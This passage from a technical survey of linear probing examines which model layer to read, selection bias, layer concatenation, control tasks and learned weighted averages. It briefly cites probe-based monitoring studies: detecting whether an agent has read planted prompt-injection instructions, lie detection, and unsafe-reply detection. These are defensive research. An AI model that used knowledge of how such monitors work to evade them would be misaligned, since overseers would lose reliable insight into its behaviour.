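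The top layer is never the best one. Across the five tasks, XLNet trails BERT by 2% to 13% at their best layers and by 9% to 34% at the top. Comparing top layers can also hide or create a difference between BERT and ELECTRA. On entities, the two are level at their best layers, but BERT is well ahead at the top. On relations, ELECTRA is ahead at their best layers, but the two tie at the top.

Even XLNet's small deficit at its best layers depends on the measure. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave the probe a learned weighted average of all layers and scored it by F1, XLNet was slightly ahead of BERT on coreference and 1.4 points ahead on relations.

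Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the late decline to the training tasks. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict a token's identity from the final layer, which may require vectors that are less contextual, whereas ELECTRA is trained to detect whether a token fits its context. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only three models, which also differ in other ways.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the training task shapes the top layer, because it changes the task while keeping the same model. They trained each model further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed it again. XLNet's dependency score fell by 58% at the top layer, from 7.26 to 3.08, but by only 4% at layer 6. The top-layer scores of BERT and ELECTRA fell by about 12%.

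Fayyaz and colleagues summarised each curve by its centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by compression. For dependencies, this is 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA. A model with the same score at every layer would get 6.0, so very different curves can have centres of gravity within a fraction of a layer of each other. The order of the models is informative, but the size of the differences is a poor guide to how far apart the peaks are.

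### The best depth in newer models

The same pattern appears in larger and more recent models. In late 2024, *Does Representation Matter?* reported that the best intermediate layer beat the last one by at least 2% on average in each of three models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 32 English tasks and more kinds of model, including Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

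Only 10 of those 32 tasks are ordinary classification. Most of the others, such as clustering and reranking, compare the vectors with one another directly. A layer can do well on them because its vectors are conveniently spaced, even if a trained probe could read the same property from the last layer. The results therefore support using middle layers for text embeddings more directly than they support claims about what a probe can read.

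Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 linear probes in their experiments on language and image models. The language experiments, published in November 2026, covered nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The researchers read the vectors at eight points inside each block: the two normalisation steps, the attention output, the residual stream after attention, three stages of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream at the end of the layer.

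The table shows three of the nine models. The gains are in percentage points over the residual stream at the top layer.

| Reading point | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 1B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer, residual stream (accuracy) | 57.6% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| 60% depth, residual stream | +0.7 | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| 60% depth, second normalisation | +3.5 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Best layer and reading point | +4.1 | +2.0 | +2.8 |

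Moving the probe to 60% depth on the residual stream changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points across the nine models. Reading the second normalisation step at the same depth raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Choosing any layer but reading only the residual stream would capture 39% of the largest possible gain on average, while always reading the second normalisation step at 60% depth captured 86%.

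The second normalisation step only rescales each token's vector after attention. This adds no information, so the gain must come from making the vectors easier for the probe to use. Part of the gain may arise because Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens. Without rescaling, tokens with long vectors dominate that average. A probe that uses only one token's vector might benefit less.

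Averaged over tasks, the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The fixed point did better than the top layer on 21 of the 24 tasks. For the sentiment of Polish reviews, the fixed point averaged 55.2% and the top layer 44.3%. The top layer did better at sorting tweets by topic, averaging 66.9% against 64.7% for the fixed point.

Probe accuracy doesn't peak early in every transformer. Skean and colleagues found that it kept rising to the last layer in four of five image transformers. The exception was AIM, which predicts patches of an image in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. Odonnat and colleagues found that middle layers can help in other kinds of image transformer too, particularly when the test images differ from those in training. When they trained one such model further on the test domain, its accuracy rose steadily towards the last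 layer, which again suggests that the last layer is best at the task it was trained for.

### Choosing the best of many layers

A researcher who probes every layer and reports the highest test score will overstate how well that layer's probe performs. Each score depends partly on chance, and the highest tends to come from a layer whose score was raised by chance.

Suppose that every layer of a model has a true accuracy of 80% and that the test set has 500 examples. The standard error of each score is then

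$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected highest score among $m$ layers is about

$$80 + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; E_m$$

where $E_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 layers and 2.23 for 48. In practice the errors are correlated, because all layers face the same test examples and neighbouring layers have similar vectors. A correlation of 0.8 serves as an illustration:

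| Layers tried | Highest score, independent errors | Highest score, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| 48 | 84.0% | 81.8% |

All of these should be 80%. Even with correlated errors, the best of 12 layers appears to beat the top layer by 1.3 points, although the two are equally good. The 48-layer model also appears to beat the 12-layer model by half a point, only because there are more layers to choose from. With 10,000 test examples, the bias for 12 correlated layers shrinks to 0.3 points.

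The remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. Researchers train a probe on each layer, pick the layer that does best on a validation set, and score only that layer on the test set. In the example, the expected test score is then 80% whichever layer they pick. When layers really differ, they will sometimes pick the second-best one, and the test score will reflect that because it measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

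*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the bias by comparing the highest score across layers with the score of a layer chosen on held-out data. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points of accuracy across tasks. Preliminary runs had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. The final version probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, and the conclusions about model size still held.

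If data are scarce, researchers can choose the layer by cross-validation instead. *READER* (2026), a study of how to identify which language model wrote a response, holds out part of the data and chooses the layer by cross-validation on the rest. It then retrains the probe at that layer and scores it once on the held-out part. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, then tests the probes on other datasets.

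Validating on held-out data helps avoid choosing a layer that scored well by chance, but the choice can still be poor if the validation data differ from the intended use. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a generic validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, far earlier than the layers it chose for the other probes. At those layers, both probes separated lies from honest answers weakly or barely at all on most evaluations. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, which the researchers chose using role-play data.

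Odonnat and colleagues also chose the best layer and reading point by test accuracy, which they acknowledge, and they present the resulting gains as upper bounds. They chose 60% depth after examining the same results, but a single rule for nine models and 24 tasks could benefit much less from chance than a separate choice for each model.

A best-layer score can still be useful if the study describes it accurately. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect whether an AI agent has read planted instructions. It presents its best-layer AUROC as the strongest readable signal. For deployment, it recommends choosing the layer beforehand on a small separate dataset.

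### Layer number or fraction of depth

Fayyaz et al. compared three models of the same depth, so layer 8 is two thirds of the way up in each. When models differ in depth, researchers have to decide which layers correspond. Skean et al. and Odonnat et al. both match layers by their fraction of total depth.

The language models in Odonnat and colleagues' study have between 16 and 48 layers. The best depth stayed between 50% and 70% across that range, so relative depth predicts the best layer much better than a fixed layer number does. For example, a depth of 60% is layer 10 in the shallowest model and layer 29 in the deepest, where layer 10 is only a fifth of the way up.

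Comparing models with the same number of layers can't show whether the best layer sits at a fixed number or a fixed fraction of depth. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best layer was deeper in larger models, but finds that layer 23 is best in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Both models have 36 layers, so layer 23 is also at the same fraction of depth. The best layer also depended on the score. Layer 23 was best by AUROC, but a measure of how much the vectors reduce uncertainty about the label peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger.

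Many curves are so flat near the top that the exact peak means little. XLNet's coreference scores for layers 5 to 9 all lie between 3.92 and 3.97. Layer 9 scores highest, but layer 5 could easily have come out ahead on a slightly different dataset. Reporting the range of layers that score about equally well is safer than reporting a single best layer.

Studies also number layers differently. Fayyaz and colleagues count the embedding layer as layer 0, while Odonnat and colleagues put 0% at the output of the first transformer layer. In a 16-layer model, this difference can shift a layer's percentage depth by about six points.

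Expressing a layer as a fraction of total depth matches positions across models, but two models may perform different computations at the same position. The best layer for entity labels is layer 9 in BERT and layer 4 in XLNet, although both have 12 layers. The prompt-injection study found such different layer-by-layer curves across its seven models that it recommends choosing the layer separately for each one.

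## Concatenating several layers

A researcher who doesn't want to choose a single layer can concatenate the vectors from several and let training determine how much the probe uses each one. The probe then receives a longer vector for each token and learns a separate weight for every number in it. The effect on the score depends on which layers are included, how many labelled examples there are and how the probe is trained.

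### Four designs with one name

Papers use "concatenation" for inputs that suit different questions.

**Layer 0 joined to the top layer** works much like conditional probing and tests whether the top layer adds anything to the word alone. The score gives no information about the layers in between. *FLERT* (Schweter and Akbik, 2020) used a related design to label names in English news, joining GloVe's static vectors to those of XLM-R, a multilingual model. This raised F1 from 91.2 to 92.2 when the XLM-R input was its last four layers, and from 94.4 to 95.6 when it was a plain average of all layers. The second gain is a little surprising because that average already included XLM-R's own embedding layer. Averaging may mix the embedding with the other layers so that a classifier can't separate them, or GloVe may contain other information about the words.

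Concatenating **the last $k$ layers** is a fixed choice that needs no search. It measures how well a classifier does with the model's final layers, which is useful for building a system but can underrate a model like XLNet, whose scores fall steeply in those layers.

Concatenating **the $k$ best-scoring layers** shows how well a probe can do when the researcher picks layers for the task. The researcher first has to rank the layers on data separate from the test set, or selection bias will inflate the result. The best layers are often adjacent and contain similar information, so a probe on five of them may do little better than a probe on one.

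Concatenating **all layers** shows whether a probe can read the property from any combination of layers at that token. This removes the choice of layer, but the input grows with the size of the model, from 9,984 numbers per token for BERT-base to 25,600 for BERT-large.

### Why more layers can lower the score

Concatenating layers cannot remove information. A linear probe can set its weights for any layer to zero, so with unlimited training data, the best probe on the concatenated layers is at least as good as the best probe on any one of them.

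Training uses the examples to determine which weights should be near zero, and with limited data it gets some of them wrong. The number of weights grows quickly as layers are added. The table assumes a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, and 17 labels, the number of word classes in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023). It leaves out the 17 offsets, which are the same in every row.

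| Input to a linear probe | Numbers per token | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 768 | 13,056 |
| Learned weighted average of 13 layers | 768 | 13,070 |
| Layer 0 and the top layer | 1,536 | 26,112 |
| Four layers | 3,072 | 52,224 |
| All 13 layers | 9,984 | 169,728 |

Compared with a single layer, the learned weighted average needs only 14 more weights, while joining all 13 layers needs 156,672 more.

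The cost of the extra inputs has an exact formula in a simpler case, least-squares regression with normally distributed inputs. Suppose that the best possible linear predictor has a squared error of $\sigma^2$. A predictor with $d$ inputs, fitted to $n$ examples, then has an expected squared error on new data of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

With 20,000 training tokens, this is $1.04\sigma^2$ for one layer and $2.00\sigma^2$ for all 13. The additional layers would have to cut $\sigma^2$ almost in half just to match the one-layer value.

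Real probes usually do better than this because researchers add a penalty on large weights, which keeps useless weights small. But the penalty can favour layers with longer vectors. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, its weights can be a tenth of the size for the same effect, so the penalty hardly restrains them. Rescaling every input to the same variance before training mostly avoids this problem.

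### Control tasks

A probe with many weights may score well because it has memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure its capacity to do so. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random label for each distinct word in the vocabulary, from the same 45 labels as the real task and with about the same frequencies.
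2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity.

The random labels follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can only predict them by identifying the word and using the label it memorised for that word. Each word has to keep the same label throughout, because if every occurrence got a new random label, even a probe that had memorised the training labels would score at chance on the test set.

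Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that the small tagging gain may come from the probe's greater capacity. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly blanking some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

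This check is more necessary with a wider input, which gives the probe more weights to store arbitrary labels and may include lower layers, where the word is easier to identify. The linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on an untrained network that only mixed ELMo's static vectors. Its accuracy on real parts of speech ranged only from 96.3% to 97.2% across the three.

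Hewitt and Liang tested only single layers, but their method also works on concatenated layers if the control probe receives the same concatenated input as the real one. Restricting the rank, which forces the weight matrix to be a product of two thinner ones, helps less with concatenated layers. With all 13 layers and 17 labels, each unit of rank adds 10,001 weights, so even a rank-1 probe is nearly as large as an unrestricted probe on one layer.

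*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model. The method reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, therefore ranked it worst of the methods compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind selectivity that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random labels. A vector that identifies the word also determines any label that depends on the word alone.

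A high control score shows that the probe could have memorised words, though it may not have done so on the real task.

Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to whatever a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

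### The named-entity comparison in the BERT paper

The habit of joining the last four layers owes much to the 2018 experiment in which Devlin and colleagues labelled names with a frozen BERT-base. These are the full results, as F1 scores on the development set of the CoNLL-2003 news data, averaged over five runs:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 91.0 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
| Weighted sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 |
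| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Last four layers concatenated | 96.1 |
| Fine-tuning all of BERT-base, for comparison | 96.4 |

Concatenating four layers beats using only the last layer by 1.2 points, but the second-to-last layer alone beats the last layer by 0.7. The fairest test of concatenation compares it with a weighted sum of the same four layers, which it beats by only 0.2 points. Devlin and colleagues also chose their training settings on this development set, so such a small difference is weak evidence.

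For XLM-R, concatenating the last four layers worked less well than taking the plain average of all layers. On the same dataset, Schweter and Akbik got an F1 of 91.2 with concatenation and 94.4 with the average. When they included text from neighbouring sentences, the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 1.9. Their comparison changes both the set of layers and the way of combining them, so the lower score may come from leaving out the lower and middle layers.

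### Results from 2026

Concatenating layers helped linear probes only a little in two recent studies. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* compared probes on one layer with probes on three adjacent layers, at four depths. The test data contained attacks, agent instructions and task types not seen in training. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four depths, with the range in brackets.

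| Probe | One layer | Three adjacent layers joined |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.964 (0.948–0.972) | 0.956 (0.921–0.971) |
| Small network with skip connections | 0.897 (0.810–0.955) | 0.909 (0.888–0.936) |

The best linear runs are practically equal, and the mean falls because the worst run is much worse. This may be because the additional weights fit details of the training attacks that don't recur in the test data. But each mean covers only four runs, so a difference of 0.008 could also be chance. The small network gained slightly from the wider input but still scored well below the linear probe.

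Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined all layers except the embeddings and compared the result with a single layer at 80% depth. One of their tasks was to detect unsafe replies to prompts from two datasets. The scores are AUROC, averaged over six models:

| Dataset and probe | Layer at 80% depth | All layers joined |
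|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, linear | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Toxic-chat, linear | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| BeaverTails, 64 hidden units | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Toxic-chat, 64 hidden units | 0.835 | 0.729 |

The linear result is striking given how little data there was. The probe had 600 training prompts but 131,072 inputs, because it joined all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each 4,096 wide. A penalty on large weights can evidently limit overfitting even in a linear probe this wide. On four-choice questions from TruthfulQA, strengthening the penalty raised the all-layer probe's AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858, compared with 0.855 for the single-layer probe.

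The probes with a hidden layer did much worse on the joined input. For Llama, the first layer of such a probe has 8.4 million weights, compared with about 262,000 when the input comes from one transformer layer. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the wider input may need a different penalty, but they did not isolate the cause.

The paper's main method keeps all the layers but shrinks the probe's input. It measures the angle between an example's joined vector and those of several hundred fixed reference examples, and gives the probe only those angles. With 600 angles, the network with 64 hidden units recovered to 0.922 on BeaverTails and 0.831 on Toxic-chat. The input also has the same width for every model, which removes one obstacle to comparing models. However, the method joins the raw vectors, so layers whose vectors have larger norms have more influence on the angle.

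Another way to limit the width is to add layers only when they help. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used probes on small language models to predict the quality scores that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, gave to answers in mathematics and science. In most cases, they had fewer than 100 examples per score. Their procedure compresses each layer's vector to 50 numbers, ranks the layers by cross-validation and starts with the best one. It then tries the next-ranked layers, up to five in total, and keeps each one only if it improves the probe's score. A layer that scores well alone can be left out because it repeats what the probe already has, so the final set may omit layers that hold the information.

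### Why the joined weights don't reveal a location

A good score on a joined input shows that some combination of the layers makes the property readable. Comparing the sizes of the probe's weights for each layer is an unreliable way to find the important layers when layers are similar.

Suppose that layer 7 computes a feature $f$ and layer 8 carries it along unchanged, as the residual stream allows. If the probe gives the feature a weight of $a$ in layer 7 and $b$ in layer 8, its output contains

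$$af + bf = (a+b)f$$

Only the sum $a + b$ affects the prediction. A penalty on squared weights makes $a$ and $b$ equal, because that minimises $a^2 + b^2$ for a given sum. The two layers then appear equally important, although only layer 7 computed the feature. Removing either layer and retraining the probe would leave its predictions almost unchanged, which could suggest that neither layer matters.

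Weights can also cancel each other. If the probe applies a matrix $A$ to layer 8 and $-A$ to layer 7, it computes

$$Ah_8 - Ah_7 = A(h_8 - h_7) = Au_8$$

In models that normalise before each block, $u_8$ is exactly the update that layer 8 added. The large weights on layer 7 only subtract what was there before that update.

The main advantage of concatenating layers is that the probe can compare them. For example, a feature might have the value $x$ after layer 7 and $x + y$ after layer 8, where $y$ determines the label and $x$ is large, irrelevant variation. A probe on layer 7 is at chance and a probe on layer 8 does poorly, but a probe on both can subtract the layer 7 value from the layer 8 value to recover $y$.

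### Training one probe per layer and averaging

The alternative is to train a separate probe on each layer and average their outputs. If the outputs are linear scores, the average over $K$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell}\left(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell\right)$$

The average of linear probes trained separately on each layer is also a linear function of the concatenated vector, with as many weights in total as a single probe on the concatenation. Because each probe is trained on only one layer, the average can't learn to subtract layer 7 from layer 8, but it has much less opportunity to overfit. It also gives the researcher a score for every layer, which the single probe does not.

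Averaging helps most when the probes make different mistakes. If each probe's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

For five layers with a correlation of 0.8, this is $0.84v$, and adding more layers cannot bring it below $0.8v$. Neighbouring layers are similar enough that large gains are unlikely.

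Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a small gain of this sort. Their method, LayerMix, chooses five layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a linear probe on each and averages the predicted probabilities. They used it to separate factual from hallucinated answers with three models and three datasets:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
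| Average of probes on all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen after the fact | 0.952 |
| LayerMix, average of five probes | 0.954 |

LayerMix scores only slightly higher than the best single layer, but it chooses its layers without using test scores. The selected layers usually form a contiguous block, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. A more flexible method, which learns to assign attention weights to the layers for each input, reached only 0.928 on the same vectors.

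Averaging over every layer worked better for Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *HalluTracer*. They predicted whether statements were true, using six models and three benchmarks. In all 18 combinations, the average of all layers' scores beat a single layer chosen on the training data. Each probe received the output of just one attention head, a small part of a layer's attention block. Such a probe misses much of what its layer contains, so the other layers could probably add more than in the experiments of Lee and colleagues.

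Guo and colleagues also tested whether some layers' scores should count more than others. The classical solution, Fisher's linear discriminant, sets the weights to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}d$$

where $d$ holds each layer's difference in average score between false and true statements, and $\Sigma$ records how the layers' scores vary together. For a model with 32 layers, $\Sigma$ contains 528 distinct numbers to estimate. The fitted weights changed AUROC by at most 0.72 points compared with the plain average. With less training data they did worse, unless the researchers shrank the estimate of $\Sigma$ towards a simpler form.

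## Learned weighted averages and their effect on scores

A learned weighted average combines the layers' vectors before the probe, instead of averaging the probes' outputs. Giving the probe this average instead of the top layer has more than once changed which model scores highest.

### The ELMo recipe

Learned weighted averages of layers come from *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ELMo. A linear classifier tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.3% against 96.8%), but the second was better for telling apart the senses of a word (an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4). Peters and colleagues therefore gave each task its own weighted sum of the layers, $x = \gamma \sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell$, where the layer weights $s_\ell$ come from a softmax over trained numbers $a_\ell$.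 Within a task, the weights are the same for every word in every sentence.

The gradient shows how training moves the weights. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on one example, $g$ is its gradient with respect to $x$, and $\bar{h} = \sum_j s_j h_j$ is the current average, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_\ell} = \gamma\, s_\ell\; g \cdot (h_\ell - \bar{h})$$

Training raises a layer's weight when moving the average towards that layer's vector would lower the loss. The gradient is scaled by the layer's current weight $s_\ell$, so small weights change slowly, and a layer that gains a large weight early can keep it.

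An average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so the formula needs $\gamma$ to rescale it. In a linear probe, the matrix $W$ could absorb the scale, so $\gamma$ adds nothing to what the probe can express, but it still affects training. When Peters and colleagues used only ELMo's last layer and left out $\gamma$, their system for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) did much worse than it had without ELMo, and training failed completely for semantic role labelling. In some cases it also helped to normalise each layer's vectors before averaging them.

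The loss sometimes included a penalty, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, where $w$ is the vector of layer weights. The penalty is smallest when all layers count equally, so a large $\lambda$ gives nearly a plain average and a small one lets the weights vary. The table compares these options on development data. The question-answering and role-labelling scores are F1, and the entailment scores are accuracy.

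| Task | Without ELMo | Last layer | All layers, $\lambda = 1$ | All layers, $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 80.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

On SQuAD, adding ELMo's last layer raised the score by 3.9 points. Averaging all the layers added another 0.3, and letting the weights differ added 0.2 more. For named entity recognition, which had less training data, the score hardly depended on $\lambda$, the setting that controls how strongly the weights are kept close to equal. The final system for that task kept them practically equal.

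These gains are small partly because ELMo has only two contextual layers. The classifiers were also large networks with recurrent or attention layers, so they could make up for much of what the last layer lacked. A learned average can improve scores more when the probe is small and the transformer is deep.

### What a shared matrix rules out

A linear probe on the weighted average computes $\sum_\ell (\gamma s_\ell W)\, h_\ell$, so every layer shares the matrix $W$. The layer weights $s_\ell$ are positive, and a negative $\gamma$ would flip the sign of all the layers together. The probe therefore cannot subtract one layer from another, which a linear probe on the concatenated layers can do.

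Take again the feature whose value is irrelevant variation $v$ after layer 7 and $v + y$ after layer 8, where $y$ determines the label. A weighted average of the two layers gives

$$s_7 v + s_8 (v + y) = v + s_8 y$$

because the weights sum to one. The signal $y$ is strongest relative to $v$ when $s_8 = 1$, which is layer 8 by itself. Adding layer 7 to the average only makes things worse.

The residual stream shows the same limit from another side. If each layer adds an update $u_k$ to what it receives, then

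$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} t_k u_k, \qquad t_k = s_k + s_{k+1} + \dots + s_L$$

The coefficients $t_k$ can only fall or stay level with depth. The embedding always enters in full, and no update can count for more than an earlier one. With equal weights on 13 vectors, for example, the first layer's update enters at 12/13 of its strength and the last layer's at 1/13. So a learned weighted average is the top layer with its later updates turned down. That is useful when the last layers overwrite something the probe needs, as they seem to do with syntax in BERT and XLNet. (In BERT itself the identity is only approximate, because of the normalisation after each addition.)

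Sharing a matrix also works best when the layers encode a property along similar directions. Shih and Harwath (2024), in *Interface Design for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, suspect that unrelated features "collide" when they occupy the same dimension in different layers and the average adds them. Neighbouring layers of a residual stream are similar, which should reduce such collisions, but distant layers may not be.

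The restriction limits overfitting, but it also makes the training problem non-convex, because the loss depends on the product of $s_\ell$ and $W$. The result can therefore depend on the starting point. Averaging more layers also doesn't always raise the score. When Devlin and colleagues labelled names with BERT, averaging the last four layers worked better than averaging all 12, although the 12-layer average could have come arbitrarily close to the four-layer one by giving the lower eight layers almost no weight.

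### BERT-base against BERT-large

In the edge probing results, one ranking clearly depends on the input. Tenney and colleagues probed both sizes of BERT twice, once with layer 0 joined to the top layer and once with the learned weighted average of all layers, including layer 0. The algebra above applies to the first step of their probe, a linear projection down to 256 numbers, though the probe as a whole isn't linear. The projection has a separate matrix for each of the two joined layers but only one matrix for all the averaged layers (13 in BERT-base and 25 in BERT-large), so neither input is a special case of the other.

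| Task (F1) | Base, layer 0 + top | Large, layer 0 + top | Base, average | Large, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | **97.0** | 96.5 | 96.7 | **96.9** |
| Constituent labelling | **83.7** | 80.1 | 86.7 | **87.0** |
| Dependency labelling | **93.0** | 91.5 | 95.1 | **95.4** |
| Entity labelling | 96.1 | **96.2** | 96.2 | **96.5** |
| Semantic role labelling | **89.4** | 88.2 | 91.3 | **92.3** |
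| Coreference | 88.7 | **89.6** | 90.2 | **91.4** |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 84.7 | **85.1** | **86.1** | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 83.0 | **83.2** | 83.8 | **84.1** |
| Winograd coreference | 53.6 | **53.8** | 54.9 | **61.4** |
| Relation classification | **78.3** | 77.6 | 82.0 | **82.4** |
| Average | **84.8** | 84.2 | 86.3 | **87.3** |

On average, BERT-base scores 0.6 points higher than BERT-large with the joined input, but BERT-large scores 1.0 point higher with the learned average and leads on nine of the ten tasks.

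Most of BERT-large's lead comes from the Winograd task, where scores are unreliable. Its sentences contain pronouns that grammar alone can't resolve, such as "they" in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy." The test set has only 379 items, and BERT-large's scores varied from the mid-50s to the high 60s between runs, with a 95% margin of about ±6. Without this task, BERT-base still leads by 0.66 points on the joined input, and BERT-large still leads by 0.41 on the weighted average.

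The gap is also larger than the noise from the test sets. The other tasks have margins of error of ±0.5 or less, except the proto-roles at ±1. If the errors are independent, the margin on the average difference over nine tasks is about ±0.3. But Tenney and colleagues repeated only the Winograd runs, so some of the gap could still come from chance differences in training.

The learned average helps the deeper model more, adding about 1.5 points to BERT-base's average score and 3.1 to BERT-large's. Tenney and colleagues attribute the improvement to intermediate layers, which hold the most relevant information. BERT-large may gain more because its top layer is further from those layers than BERT-base's is.

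In constituent labelling, the choice of layers changes how much context appears to help. BERT-large's lexical baseline scores 69.0. Joining layer 0 to the top layer raises the score by 11.1 points, while the learned average raises it by 18.0. These gains remove 36% and 58% of the error left by the baseline. For BERT-base, the gains are 15.3 and 18.3 points. A researcher who used only the joined input would therefore conclude that BERT-large benefits much less from context than BERT-base, although the two models gain almost the same amount with the learned average.

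The joined input occasionally scores higher than the weighted average, by 0.3 points for part-of-speech tagging in BERT-base and by 0.3 or 0.4 points for entities, relations and both sets of proto-roles in GPT. Giving the word's own embedding a separate matrix may help a little on tasks where the word is a strong clue, though differences this small could be due to chance.

The same problem affected an earlier version of the study, which compared a different pair of models, ELMo and GPT. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe a learned weighted average of ELMo's layers but only layer 0 and the top layer of GPT, and concluded that ELMo was better overall. With those inputs, GPT averaged 83.2 and ELMo 84.4. When they later used a learned average for GPT too, it also reached 84.4, and they withdrew the conclusion.

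### Last layer against weighted sum in speech

The learned weighted average is a standard method in speech research. The SUPERB benchmark attaches small classifiers to frozen speech models and feeds them a weighted sum of all layers, with separate weights for each task. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) used SUPERB to test 33 models on 15 tasks. They also tested eight of the models on five of the tasks with the older protocol, which uses only the last layer.

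These are the results for four of the models. Each cell gives the last-layer score and then the weighted-sum score. Lower is better for phone errors (a phone is a single speech sound), and higher is better for the other measures.

| Model | Phone error rate | Speaker identification | Intent of a command | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERA | 47.53 → 49.17 | 58.67 → 57.57 | 48.80 → 58.42 | 54.76 → 56.27 |
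| wav2vec | 32.39 → 31.58 | 44.88 → 56.56 | 78.91 → 84.92 | 58.17 → 59.79 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 28.37 → 5.74 | 45.62 → 75.18 | 58.34 → 92.35 | 56.93 → 63.43 |
| HuBERT Base | 6.85 → 5.41 | 64.84 → 81.42 | 95.94 → 98.34 | 62.94 → 64.92 |

In phone recognition, wav2vec 2.0 Base has four times the error rate of HuBERT Base when the classifier uses only the last layer. When it uses a learned weighted sum of the layers, the gap shrinks from 21.5 percentage points to 0.3. wav2vec 2.0 does encode the information needed for the task, but its last layer doesn't encode it in a form the classifier can use.

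The ranking of wav2vec 2.0 and the original wav2vec also reverses on intent, emotion and keyword spotting. The original scores higher when both models supply their last layer, but wav2vec 2.0 scores higher with the weighted sum. On intent, wav2vec 2.0 goes from 20.6 points behind to 7.4 points ahead.

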